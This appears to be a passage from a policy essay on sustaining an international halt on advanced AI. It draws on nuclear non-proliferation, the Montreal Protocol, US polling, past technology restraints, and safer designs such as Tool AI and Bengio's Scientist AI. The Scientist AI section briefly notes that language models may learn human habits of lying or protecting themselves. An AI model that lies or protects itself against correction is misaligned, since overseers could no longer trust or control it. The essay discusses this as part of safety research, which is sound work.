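The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, turned this into a bargain. It recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises never to make or acquire nuclear weapons and accepts IAEA inspections of its nuclear material. In return, Article IV confirms members' right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits them all to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge. In Article VI, the nuclear powers also promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Any member can leave with three months' notice.

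Governments gave much of the help directly to each other. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) counted more than 2,000 civil nuclear agreements between pairs of countries from 1950 to 2000. The IAEA also runs a Technical Cooperation programme, funded largely by voluntary donations, which provides training, experts and equipment for uses such as power, medicine and farming. In 2018 remarks on New Paradigms Forum, the American official Christopher Ford said that the United States, the largest donor, had given more than $374 million since 2010 on top of its regular contributions. That is less than $50 million a year. According to the Stimson Center's *The Role of the IAEA in Balancing Security and Development Priorities*, some governments in poorer countries have distanced themselves from the agency because they can't see how it would help them.

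Suppliers also tied the help poorly to the promise. The IAEA gives technical help to its members whether or not they have joined the treaty. Fuhrmann's dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy* (2008), found that countries pursuing nuclear weapons were more likely to receive civil nuclear technology, while countries that had legally renounced them were less likely to. He argues that suppliers mostly used nuclear trade to strengthen their allies and court the enemies of their enemies. A second article, *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009), found very little evidence that concern about the spread of weapons guided suppliers' choices.

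The clearest case is India, which has nuclear weapons and never signed the treaty. In 2005 the United States agreed to sell it nuclear fuel and reactor parts anyway. Fuhrmann attributes this to a wish to balance China. The nuclear record is therefore a weak test of whether rewarding restraint works, because governments often shared nuclear technology for other reasons.

### Did civil help spread the bomb?

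Using his 2,000 agreements, Fuhrmann found that countries that received more civil nuclear help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed, especially if they also faced a security threat. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raised the odds, and he concluded that no assistance is "proliferation-proof". He argues that this is because civil help creates a pool of experts and a nuclear bureaucracy, which make a weapons programme cheaper to start and easier to finish.

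*Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow, 2014) examined the IAEA's technical help, which earlier studies had left out. It found that countries were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons if they had received help with the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes making reactor fuel from uranium and handling it after use. The skills this requires can also be used to produce material for bombs.

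These findings don't prove that the help caused the weapons programmes. A government that is thinking about a bomb has a good reason to ask for civil technology first, and Fuhrmann reports that suppliers were more willing to help such governments. Hymans (2011) argues that civil cooperation may often have held back the weapons capacity of developing countries.

The most thorough reply is *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017). Miller used data on each country for each year from 1954 to 2000 to test whether countries with a power reactor running or under construction were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. He also compared how often weapons programmes succeeded, how well American intelligence assessed them and how often the United States imposed sanctions.

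| | No nuclear energy programme | Nuclear energy programme |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year | 0.20% | 0.51% |
| Weapons programmes that produced a bomb | 3 of 8 | 4 of 9 |
| American assessments that underestimated a weapons programme | 51.5% | 14.8% |
| Years of a weapons programme in which the United States had sanctions in place | 8.9% | 29% |

The first row is weak evidence against civil help, because its percentages imply only about 15 new weapons programmes in the whole period, four of them in countries with an energy programme. Once Miller allowed for wealth and industry, a country with an energy programme had about 40% higher odds of seeking weapons, which he couldn't distinguish from no effect. Having an industrial base raised the odds about sevenfold. When he counted only running reactors, countries with them were slightly less likely to start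 a weapons programme.

Miller admits that his tests have limited statistical power. With so few cases, they can't rule out a moderate effect, but they do count against the old belief that power reactors naturally lead to bombs.

Miller gives two reasons why they don't. One is that a civil programme attracts the attention of foreign suppliers, inspectors and spies, whereas a secret programme may go unnoticed. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq and thought Iraq would need a foreign reactor to get a bomb by the 1990s. Iraq went on to acquire uranium enrichment technology largely unnoticed, and was probably only a few years from a crude weapon when the 1991 Gulf War ended the programme.

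The other reason is that most power reactors need fuel from abroad. When Miller was writing, 31 countries had operating reactors, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type. In 1977 Taiwanese officials met to discuss American demands about their nuclear programme. Most said Taiwan had to accept, because nuclear plants would soon supply half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. Taiwan gave up its weapons programme in the late 1970s, as did South Korea, which faced similar threats from the United States and Canada.

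Both countries also depended on American protection, so the fuel was only part of the pressure. Miller says these are easy cases for his argument, since a friend of the United States has more reason to give in. France, South Africa, India and Pakistan all built nuclear weapons while they had nuclear energy programmes.

Fuhrmann and Miller may both be right, because they measured different kinds of help. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power and never started building a reactor. Those countries might have gained training and contacts without coming to depend on a supplier for fuel. Miller left out research reactors. A country keeps the knowledge it receives, but a power station needs new fuel every year or two. If so, the kind of help matters more than the amount, though neither study tests that directly.

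### When a payment backfires

A payment gives a member a reason to stay, but it can also make leaving more attractive. Suppose that a member receives a benefit worth b a year for as long as it stays, and discounts the future at a rate d. If it leaves, it keeps a fraction k of the benefit. Let G be the value of successfully breaking out of the regime, and suppose that the payment raises the chance of success by Δq. The payment then strengthens the regime only if

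(1 − k) × b/d > Δq × G.

The left side is what the member would lose by leaving, and the right side is what the payment adds to the temptation to leave.

If b is 1% of national income and d is 5%, the stream of payments is worth a fifth of one year's income. If a successful breakout would be worth ten years' income, the payments backfire when they raise the chance of success by more than 2 percentage points. That limit falls to 1 percentage point if the member could keep half the benefit after leaving. With a prize this large, even a generous benefit does harm if it helps much with forbidden work.

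The nuclear cases fit this fairly well. In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States sold India the heavy water to run it. India used plutonium from that reactor in its first nuclear explosion, in 1974. Canada then cut off nuclear cooperation, but India still had the reactor, so k was close to 1.

Sweden, by contrast, gave up the idea of a bomb. It had started a civil programme in the late 1940s partly to prepare for building one, but by the early 1960s its nuclear officials had decided that reactors running on enriched uranium made more financial sense. These reactors produced plutonium less suited to weapons, and Sweden would have to buy their fuel from the United States and accept inspections. According to Miller, the United States deliberately kept this fuel cheap to draw countries towards the safer kind of reactor. That lowered both k and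 Δq, and it helped persuade Sweden not to pursue a bomb, though Sweden had other reasons too.

American negotiators later wrote the same idea into agreements. In *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making*, Cleary describes deals in which the United Arab Emirates and then Taiwan promised not to make nuclear fuel and received American civil cooperation. People call this arrangement the "gold standard", although a senior State Department official said she disliked the term because it made other agreements look inadequate.

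Countries that promise benefits also have to deliver them. In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for power reactors from an American-led consortium. The consortium didn't begin building the first reactor until 2002, and it stopped the following year, after the United States had accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The Americans had good reason to stop helping a government that was cheating, but after eight years the deal had given North Korea no working reactor that it could lose by breaking the agreement. Other governments may also have learned from the deal that a weapons programme is a good way to get an offer of benefits.

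The formula assumes that the supplier notices when a member breaks the rules. A member that cheats secretly keeps receiving the benefit until it is caught, so benefits deter open withdrawal better than they deter hidden research. A benefit that brings foreign staff and inspectors into the country helps deter both.

### Paying for safer substitutes

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a more encouraging example. It limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Poorer countries used little of these chemicals but expected to use much more as they grew richer, and China and India stayed out at first. In 1990 the members agreed to create a Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries would pay poorer countries' extra costs of switching to substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations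 had joined.

Richer countries have since put more than $4 billion into the fund. It pays for work such as converting a refrigerator factory, closing a chemical plant and training technicians. Poorer countries hold half the seats on the committee that runs it, and they got about ten extra years to meet the original limits. The protocol also restricts trade in the chemicals with countries outside it, which gave those countries another reason to join. It is hard to say how much of the success came from the fund, because the trade restrictions and the arrival of affordable substitutes also encouraged countries to give up the chemicals.

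In the formula, Δq was close to zero, because a country that learns to make refrigerators without CFCs gets no better at making CFCs. The prize for breaking out was also small, since a cheat gains only a cheaper chemical. Some people cheated anyway. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising again, and later measurements traced much of the rise to eastern China. Emissions fell after the Chinese authorities cracked down. Monitoring stations can detect CFCs released anywhere in the world, but inspectors have nothing similar for AI research.

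Even here, many of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 the members agreed to cut those back too. But the substitutes didn't recreate the danger that the treaty was meant to prevent. To copy the fund, an AI regime would need to give away something that is useful to recipients but doesn't help anyone build a more dangerous system.

### What an AI regime could share

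*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis and colleagues, 2025) divides the ways of sharing AI's benefits into sharing inputs such as computing power, sharing access to AI systems, and sharing the money made from AI. These differ greatly in what a member could keep after leaving the agreement and how it could use what it kept.

| What members receive | Who can withdraw it | Use in forbidden development |
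|---|---|---|
| Money | The donors, who can stop future payments | Could buy chips or pay researchers, unless they tie it to particular projects |
| Finished services, such as reading medical scans | The company or country that runs them, at once | Very little |
| Access to a general model | The company or country that runs it, at once | Can help with AI research, and its answers can train a copy |
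| Chips on the member's own territory | Nobody, unless the chips have remote locks, though suppliers can refuse replacements | High |
| Model weights | Nobody | High, because the member can train the model further |

Benefits further down the table give the receiving country more independence, which governments tend to want. A health ministry that relies on a foreign model has to worry that the supplier will raise its prices or fall out with the ministry's government. A country with its own chips has less to worry about, but the chips also give it the means to cheat.

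*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), written by a former OpenAI employee, is the proposal closest to the nuclear treaty. It calls for the United States and its allies to lead a group of states that commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits and keeping dangerous systems from non-members. The benefits would partly compensate for the cost of the rules. They could include subsidised access to frontier models, help with adapting them to local needs, computing power reserved for running them, training for local experts, and cash. O'Keefe wants recipient countries to have a large say in choosing the benefits, since the IAEA's programmes have disappointed many of their intended beneficiaries and China may offer technology with fewer conditions.

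Members would check each other's compliance alongside experts from a central body, and a country that broke the rules could lose its access to advanced chips and models. This threat depends on a near-monopoly. In 2024, the United States and its democratic allies in Asia and Europe contributed more than 90% of the value of the AI chip supply chain. An expelled member could buy from China instead if China builds a complete supply chain of its own.

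O'Keefe recognizes that a country could join, collect chips and model weights, and then leave with them. He therefore wants benefits to be "simultaneously empowering to recipient states and robust to their defection", and says that designing the tools for this may be crucial. Most of the benefits he lists are fairly robust to defection if the computers stay in a country that the group trusts. Cash and trained experts are harder to take back, and Fuhrmann's findings are a reason to worry about the experts in particular.

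In a 2024 essay that Carlsmith quotes, Amodei made a more forceful proposal, in which a coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, scale up AI quickly and deny chips to its adversaries to slow them down. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority, while offering a share of the benefits to more and more countries in exchange for their support. He hoped that non-democracies would eventually join. Carlsmith points out that such a coalition could also enforce limits on AI development, though Amodei's essay wasn't mainly about safety.

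In the quoted passage, Amodei doesn't say what form the benefits would take. The coalition would control the chips and the best models, so it could withdraw almost any benefit except weights and hardware it had already handed over. This would give it a great deal of leverage over the other countries, which would have little over it. If the coalition became strong enough to impose its rules by force, it would no longer need their support and could stop sharing the benefits. A fund like the Montreal Protocol's, where the recipients have half the votes, would give them more reason to believe the coalition's promise, although a dominant coalition could ignore those votes too.

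Work on American chip exports addresses some of the same questions more practically. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended tiered access to chips for different countries, with more generous treatment for partners such as India, Israel and Poland, and using chips to make deals with countries that lean towards neither Washington nor Beijing. It warned that overly tight controls would cut American companies off from large markets, while loose ones would let smuggling to China continue.

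Chips are an attractive bargaining tool because so many governments want them. But they are a poor reward for restraint, because a member that leaves the agreement keeps its chips and can use them to train AI. Chips wear out, so a member that needs replacements would still lose something by leaving. Shorter supply contracts, or chips that stop working without a regularly renewed electronic licence, would make members more dependent on the supplier.

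CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, suggested that the United States help develop useful AI applications and share them with other countries, partly so that those countries would feel less need for their own frontier computing power. The United States did something similar with cheap reactor fuel. A country that gets good medical, farming and translation software from abroad has less reason to build a large cluster, and the software is little help in training a more powerful model. CNAS wanted to preserve the American lead, and it also recommended safeguards on data centres in the Gulf so that Saudi Arabia and the Emirates wouldn't overtake the United States in computing power. A neutral body could share applications in the same way to support a halt.

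There is some evidence that access to AI attracts members. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) reports that Israel and Qatar, which have no diplomatic relations, joined the same American-led AI framework within 48 hours of each other in January 2026. But they joined to take part in building AI, and it is much easier to persuade states to do that than to give AI up.

### What a halt has left to offer

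All of these schemes reward their members with the benefits of continued AI progress. O'Keefe's group would keep developing frontier models and share the ones that pass safety tests, and Amodei's coalition would have more to share the faster it scaled. A halt that rules out more advanced AI loses the most valuable thing it could have shared, so it has to offer existing AI or something else.

Access to existing AI is a reasonable first benefit to share. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would leave current services running, so richer members could pay for poorer ones to use them. Carlsmith thinks a halt without plans for harmless applications is less likely to win support in the first place. He concedes in a note that this isn't obvious, since a simple shutdown is easier to explain and may be closer to what many of its supporters want.

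Access to a fixed level of AI soon becomes a weak bargaining tool. If the cost of a given capability kept falling at Epoch AI's estimate of 13-fold a year, a service that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 next year and $6 the year after. People in the member countries would still benefit from it, but their governments could easily pay for it themselves. Prices would probably fall more slowly under a halt that restricted research. Even so, a country that has already downloaded a good model with published weights loses little by being expelled from a sharing scheme.

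Meanwhile, the temptation to leave would grow. In the earlier example, a payment of 1% of national income outweighs a 2% chance of a successful breakout. If better algorithms raised that chance by 2 percentage points every year, the payment would have to rise by another 1% of national income every year. No fund could sustain that for long, so a halt can't use payments to make up for weak limits on research.

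Members could also offer benefits unrelated to AI, such as cash, trade or protection. This may work for smaller countries, and American protection clearly mattered to Taiwan and South Korea. It can't do much to persuade the United States and China, which would be the main donors. Neither would give up a chance at lasting dominance for a grant, and each would mainly want to know that the other had stopped. Sharing benefits is therefore most useful for persuading other countries, which might otherwise host secret data centres, sell chips to a cheat or refuse to join.

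The most valuable reward a halt could offer its members is a guaranteed share of what superintelligence produces, if researchers learn to build it safely. Members could agree now that every country that kept the rules will get this share. They give up nothing today by promising it, and nobody can use the promise to train a model. It could matter even to a great power, since a guaranteed share makes losing the race less frightening. But a government will value the promise only if it believes that the halt will end and that whoever builds the first safe system will honour the promise.

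## Whether voters and industry would accept lasting restraint

A government can honour that promise, or stay in a halt at all, only if its own voters and companies let it. American voters currently seem willing. In a September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, 64% said AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slow (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said it was too fast.

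### What the polls measure

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys that asked random samples different questions about AI, because answers depend on the wording. All five found more Americans negative about AI than positive. In a Pew survey that offered a middle answer, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. In a separate Quinnipiac poll, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

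Many people also want the government to act. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 65% think the government has done too little to regulate AI. Even among respondents who expect AI to be very good for the country, 43% agree, according to ScienceBlog.

Worry about AI has grown unevenly. In yearly figures from Pew Research Center (2026), the share of people more concerned than excited about AI jumped from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and has stayed within two points of that since, even as AI improved greatly. Attitudes in Gallup (2026) shifted more, improving for two years and then worsening in 2026. Nearly four in ten people now think AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, as Semafor reported. A 20-year halt would have to last through several swings like that.

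In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten people said that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government. Most said the same of economic growth, and about half said it of technological innovation (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). People rated each goal separately, so they could endorse all of them without having to give anything up.

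A 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank on technology and national security, gave people something closer to a real choice. It found that 80% wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, while 9% wanted AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. But slower development is a mild sacrifice. To find out whether people would support a halt in its tenth year, a pollster would at least have to name the losses, such as a cancer treatment that might otherwise have arrived. Even then, people may be bad at predicting how they'll feel about a loss they haven't yet experienced. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) suggests that many would feel they were giving something up.

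### The 2026 midterm elections

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided dozens of local measures about data centres. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) counted 47. The side that wanted restrictions won 46 of them, with 73% of all the votes. Other trackers counted 41 measures and also found that this side lost only one.

Lundry thinks these votes were mostly about the cost of living. In a survey that OpenAI paid for, 23% of voters named higher electricity bills as their main worry about data centres, and 15% named harm from AI. New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centres in the country as a whole, but 65% opposed one in their own town. A halt needs support for a national policy, and fewer voters opposed data centres at the national level. If developers paid for their own power stations or built in deserts, some of the opposition would disappear without anyone changing their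 mind about superintelligence.

Estimates of how much AI affected votes for Congress differ widely. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. But the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1% (quoted in Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

An experiment in the OpenAI-funded survey helps to explain the gap. Interviewers asked half the sample how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". They first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and only 33% said yes. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concludes that AI decided few votes outside some local contests. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI,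 Crypto and Tech* partly attributes the Democrats' victory to anxiety about AI and technology.

Broad but shallow support can be enough to pass a law. Hashim expects Congress to pass tough safety standards early in 2027, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models, though the president would still have to sign them. Keeping a law for decades is harder, because the people who lose money from it will still be following the issue after most voters have stopped.

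### Companies, users and patients

Investors value a fast-growing company mostly for profits it hasn't made yet. In a standard formula, if profits grow at a steady yearly rate g and investors require a return of r, the company is worth

E/(r − g),

where E is next year's profit. With r at 10% and g at 6%, the company is worth 25 times its profit. If a halt cut g to 2%, it would be worth 12.5 times its profit. Its shareholders would lose half their money on the day investors began to believe in the halt, even if the company was still selling as much as before. A company that doesn't yet make a profit is more exposed, because all of its value lies in the future.

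The construction industry would lose too. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term local moratoria alone could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data centre capacity. Some towns want that investment. At the panel Mills reported on, Andrew Mamo, an adviser to Democratic candidates, said a national ban on building data centres would be a bad idea for this reason.

Commercial pressure to end the halt would probably be strongest at the start. People who bought shares after the price fell would have lost nothing. Owners of data centres could keep running existing services, and they would have less money at stake as their chips wore out. But shareholders would still gain if the halt ended (in the example, they would double their money), so companies would have a reason to lobby at every renewal.

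The AI industry's election spending achieved little in 2026. Gage (2026) reports in *The AI Factions* that super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on American elections, spent $27.9 million supporting faster AI development and $44.4 million supporting stricter rules. The largest pro-industry network, Leading the Future, lost all three competitive general-election races it entered, though Gage warns that it's hard to separate the effect of money from that of the Democratic wave. The network has more than $20 million left and says it is preparing for 2028.

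A long halt might also split the side that wants stricter rules. Anthropic gave $40 million to a non-profit on that side, but Amodei wants to slow frontier development, not stop it. If Congress debated a ten-year halt, Anthropic could easily end up funding the same side as Leading the Future.

People who already rely on AI are a weaker source of pressure against restraint than one might expect. Landymore, in *Americans Have Turned Against AI in Incredible Numbers*, notes that Americans use chatbots more than ever while their opinion of AI stays low. Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, describes a Gallup study in which rich countries with many daily users tended to be more fearful about the future. Wide use therefore doesn't guarantee support. A halt that left current services running would take nothing away from users, and people rarely miss improvements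 they have never seen. When voters in Buchanan's focus groups heard that data centres support satellite navigation and Netflix, some replied that those already worked fine.

Patients may be harder to satisfy. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to existing cell lines, because he objected to paying for the destruction of more embryos. Patients' groups hoped the cells would lead to cures for paralysis, diabetes and Parkinson's disease. The actors Christopher Reeve, who was paralysed, and Michael J. Fox, who has Parkinson's, campaigned against the limit. In 2004 Californians voted to spend $3 billion of state money on stem cell research, and in 2009 President Barack Obama lifted Bush's restriction.

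The limit had lasted seven and a half years, and no regulator had yet approved a treatment made from embryonic stem cells, but the hope of a cure was enough to bring patients into politics. Superintelligence offers a vaguer hope, since nobody can name a drug that a halt is holding back. But that hope covers every disease, so almost every patients' group would have the same reason to campaign.

### Restraints that lasted longer

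Germany first agreed to phase out nuclear power in 2000. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, then reversed that decision after the Fukushima accident in 2011. It closed eight of the country's 17 reactors and set a deadline of 2022 for the rest. The last three shut in April 2023, a few months late because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

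Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, in *The private and external costs of Germany’s nuclear phase-out*, used hourly data from power plants to estimate the effects of the closures after Fukushima. Coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power, at a cost to society of €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Most of this cost came from the increased risk of death from air pollution. In a 2019 draft, they estimated about 1,100 deaths a year and a total cost of $12 billion. They later lowered the cost estimate, so the best estimate of deaths is probably lower too. They conclude that policymakers would have to significantly overestimate the danger of a nuclear accident to think the closures worthwhile.

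Yet the nuclear phase-out stayed popular for years. emLab's *Out of phase* cites a 2015 survey in which 81% of Germans supported it. The cost works out at roughly €35 to €100 per person per year, and nobody could tell which deaths from heart or lung disease came from the extra coal. Opinion turned only when energy became visibly scarce. In April 2023, a poll for the broadcaster ARD found that 59% thought closing the last reactors was wrong. The government closed them anyway, and the operators began dismantling them. The policy continued after losing majority support partly because it is very hard to undo.

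European restrictions on genetically modified crops have lasted even longer. In 1998 the European Union stopped approving new ones. The United States, Canada and Argentina brought a trade complaint in 2003, and approvals resumed the following year under stricter rules, but mostly for imports. European farmers still grow only one such crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain. In 2015 more than half the member states banned cultivation in all or part of their territory. European farmers do feed their animals large amounts of imported genetically modified soya, so shoppers gave up little they would notice. The rules may be loosening now, since EU negotiators agreed in December 2025 to relax them for many gene-edited plants.

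Resistance to these crops may have harmed poor children in Asia the most. Scientists developed Golden Rice around 2000 to supply vitamin A, which many of those children lack. The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that India had lost at least 1.4 million years of life over a decade because of the delay in introducing it. Technical problems caused some of that delay, so regulation and protest are not responsible for all of it. But even if the true figure is much smaller, the people harmed had almost no influence over the policy.

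A much smaller restraint ended sooner. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for "gain-of-function" experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause affected around 20 projects, and officials soon exempted some of them. Scientists disagreed about whether it held back useful work on vaccines, but the public barely noticed. Officials had always described the pause as temporary, and they lifted it in December 2017 after replacing it with a procedure for reviewing such projects. By May 2025, after years of argument about whether covid-19 came from a laboratory, the danger seemed more real, and President Trump ordered a new pause.

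Restraint on human reproductive cloning is the clearest success. Scottish scientists announced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1997. Dozens of countries have since banned the cloning of people. The United States has no federal ban, but several states do. Nearly 30 years later, nobody has credibly reported a cloned baby, although Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018. Gallup has usually found that more than 80% of Americans consider human cloning morally wrong. Cloning is also dangerous, since Dolly was the only success in 277 attempts, and infertile couples have other ways to have children. Researchers kept the part of the technology they most wanted. Britain, for example, bans cloned babies but allows scientists to clone embryos for research.

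| Restraint | Duration | Main cost | What ended or preserved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| German nuclear phase-out | Government set the deadline in 2011; last reactors closed in 2023 | €3–8 billion a year, mostly deaths from air pollution | Other sources of power, hidden costs, dismantled reactors |
| Growing genetically modified crops in the EU | Since 1998, with one main exception | Lower farm output; possibly deaths abroad | Imports, distrust of the technology, national bans |
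| US funding for gain-of-function research | 2014 to 2017, and a new pause in 2025 | Delays to about 20 projects | A review procedure ended the first pause |
| US funding for new embryonic stem cell lines | 2001 to 2009 | Slower research on hoped-for cures | Patients' campaigns and a new president |
| Human reproductive cloning | Since the late 1990s | Very small | Moral conviction, danger, other routes to parenthood |

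The German and European cases count against the claim that people will always abandon a safety measure unless it gives them the benefit they gave up. Germans never got cheap nuclear power back, and European farmers never got most of the new crops. But Germans still had electricity and Europeans still had plenty of food, so neither case tests whether people would accept a long halt that left them without a good substitute.

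### How similar is AI?

Existing AI systems could substitute for more advanced ones in some uses, though how much they could do is a separate question. For other uses, the loss would be hard to see. Suppose more advanced AI would have added one percentage point a year to economic growth. After ten years of a halt, incomes would be nearly 10% lower than they could have been, but they wouldn't have fallen, and the loss wouldn't appear on anyone's bills. In this respect, a halt on AI resembles the German phase-out before the energy crisis.

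The losses stay hidden only if no other country gets the benefits. If one country halted advanced AI and another used it to cure a common cancer, patients in the first country would know. A halt in a single country would therefore face much more domestic pressure than a worldwide one, even if both gave up the same benefits.

A halt would also have visible winners. According to Semafor, nearly eight in ten Americans in the Gallup survey expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade. Workers who believe a halt is protecting their jobs have a strong reason to defend it, and they are much easier to organise than people who might have been slightly richer without it. None of the older restraints had so many potential supporters with a personal stake. These workers might lose interest, though, if unemployment rose despite the halt.

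Moral conviction about AI is weaker and more mixed than it is about cloning. Some people oppose AI because it might kill everyone, others because they worry about their jobs or electricity bills or dislike technology companies. Many of these opponents use AI every day, whereas almost no one who opposes human cloning uses it. A coalition with so many motives can grow quickly, but a government could break it up by addressing electricity bills and jobs separately.

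Even strong conviction doesn't restrain everybody. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twins, although Chinese rules prohibited it. Scientists around the world condemned him, and he later went to prison. His experiment was appalling for the families involved but didn't endanger anyone else, whereas a similar breach by a group training dangerous AI could endanger people with no connection to it.

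A halt on AI would also be easier to reverse than the German phase-out. Nobody can restart a dismantled reactor, but a country that stops training new models still has its chips and researchers. If the halt rested on an executive order, a new president could end it on the first day in office, much as Obama ended the stem cell limit within two months. The local votes against data centres may be harder to reverse because data centres take time to build, but they don't affect existing ones or those that companies build abroad.

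The biggest difference is that AI has military value, whereas Germany's military didn't need the country's power stations and no army wanted cloned babies. A president who feared losing a military lead to China might leave a halt even if voters were content with it. Voters seem less worried about China, since Ortutay and Sanders report that somewhat fewer than half of Americans in the AP-NORC poll rated competition with it as a high priority. For the first several years of a worldwide halt, a government that fears a rival therefore seems more likely to end it than voters who grow tired of it.

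## How much benefit is possible without superintelligence

Voters, patients and governments would accept a long halt more easily if they gave up little by it, and how much they give up depends on what they can get from AI short of superintelligence. Carlsmith's definition of victory allows for this, because benefits comparable to those of superintelligence count however people get them. A society that never builds superintelligence might therefore give up most of what AI could offer, or only a small part of it.

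### Tools instead of agents

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, thinks people "may lose surprisingly little" by not building superintelligence. He argues this in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep The Future Human*. He judges an AI system by its autonomy (how far it acts without supervision), its generality (how many kinds of task it can do) and its intelligence (how well it does them). He would ban systems that rank high on all three, and he calls the rest "Tool AI".

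A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous, but it isn't general or especially clever. AlphaGo plays Go better than any person but can do nothing else. Systems that rank high on two of the properties, such as a brilliant general adviser that only answers questions, are more useful and more dangerous, and Aguirre would allow them only with great care.

Narrow systems can be very valuable. According to Aguirre, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundred-thousandth of the computing that went into GPT-4. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require permission only above a higher level than that, so even a strict compute cap would allow tools like AlphaFold.

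For broader work, Aguirre suggests connecting several limited systems with ordinary software, so that people can check what passes between them. He also wants guarantees like those engineers give for other dangerous machines, with a numerical estimate of the chance of failure and reasons to believe it. Eventually a developer might prove mathematically that people can always switch a system off. When he wrote, researchers could prove only simple properties of short programs, but he hoped that AI would help them write longer proofs.

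Another route is to improve human thinking, with drugs, brain implants, genetic selection of embryos or computer emulations of brains. All of these look slow. Children selected as embryos would take at least twenty years to become researchers. In 2024 scientists published a complete map of the connections in an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many, and researchers would still have to turn a map of it into a working emulation. An emulated scientist running at high speed would also be autonomous, general and very capable, the combination Aguirre wants to avoid.

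### An AI that only answers questions

Aguirre's approach limits what each system can do. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, would allow a system to be both general and highly intelligent but give it no goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, call this design "Scientist AI". Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to build it, with $40 million from donors, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*

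The design has two parts. One generates theories about what causes what and gives each a probability based on the evidence. The other uses all the plausible theories together to estimate how likely an answer is. The system keeps no memory between questions, so it can't easily carry a plan from one to the next.

Scientist AI would also learn from text differently from an ordinary language model, which learns to continue what people have written and may pick up their habits of lying or protecting themselves. Scientist AI would record that somebody wrote a sentence and treat whether it is true as a separate question. Users could then ask what is probably true rather than what a person would probably say.

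Such a system could still guide experiments, by looking for the ones that would tell researchers most. Suppose a disease has two equally likely explanations. A certain blood test would come back positive 90% of the time under one explanation and 10% of the time under the other. The expected gain in information is the uncertainty about the result minus the uncertainty that would remain if researchers already knew the explanation:

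1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

A perfect test would give 1 bit of information, enough to settle which of the two explanations is right, while a test that came back positive 90% of the time under both would give none. The AI would rank possible experiments by how much information it expected each to give, and people would decide which to run.

In a later paper, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, prove a limit on the risk that training accidentally produces a dangerous system:

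chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

They group all possible predictors by how well each meets the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a million. They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many errors that fit together. They expect C to be small because training never rewards the system for the effects of its answers.

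These are plausible reasons, but nobody has measured either number in a real system. The paper also sets out requirements for sorting text into facts and claims but doesn't give a finished method.

### How a tool becomes an agent

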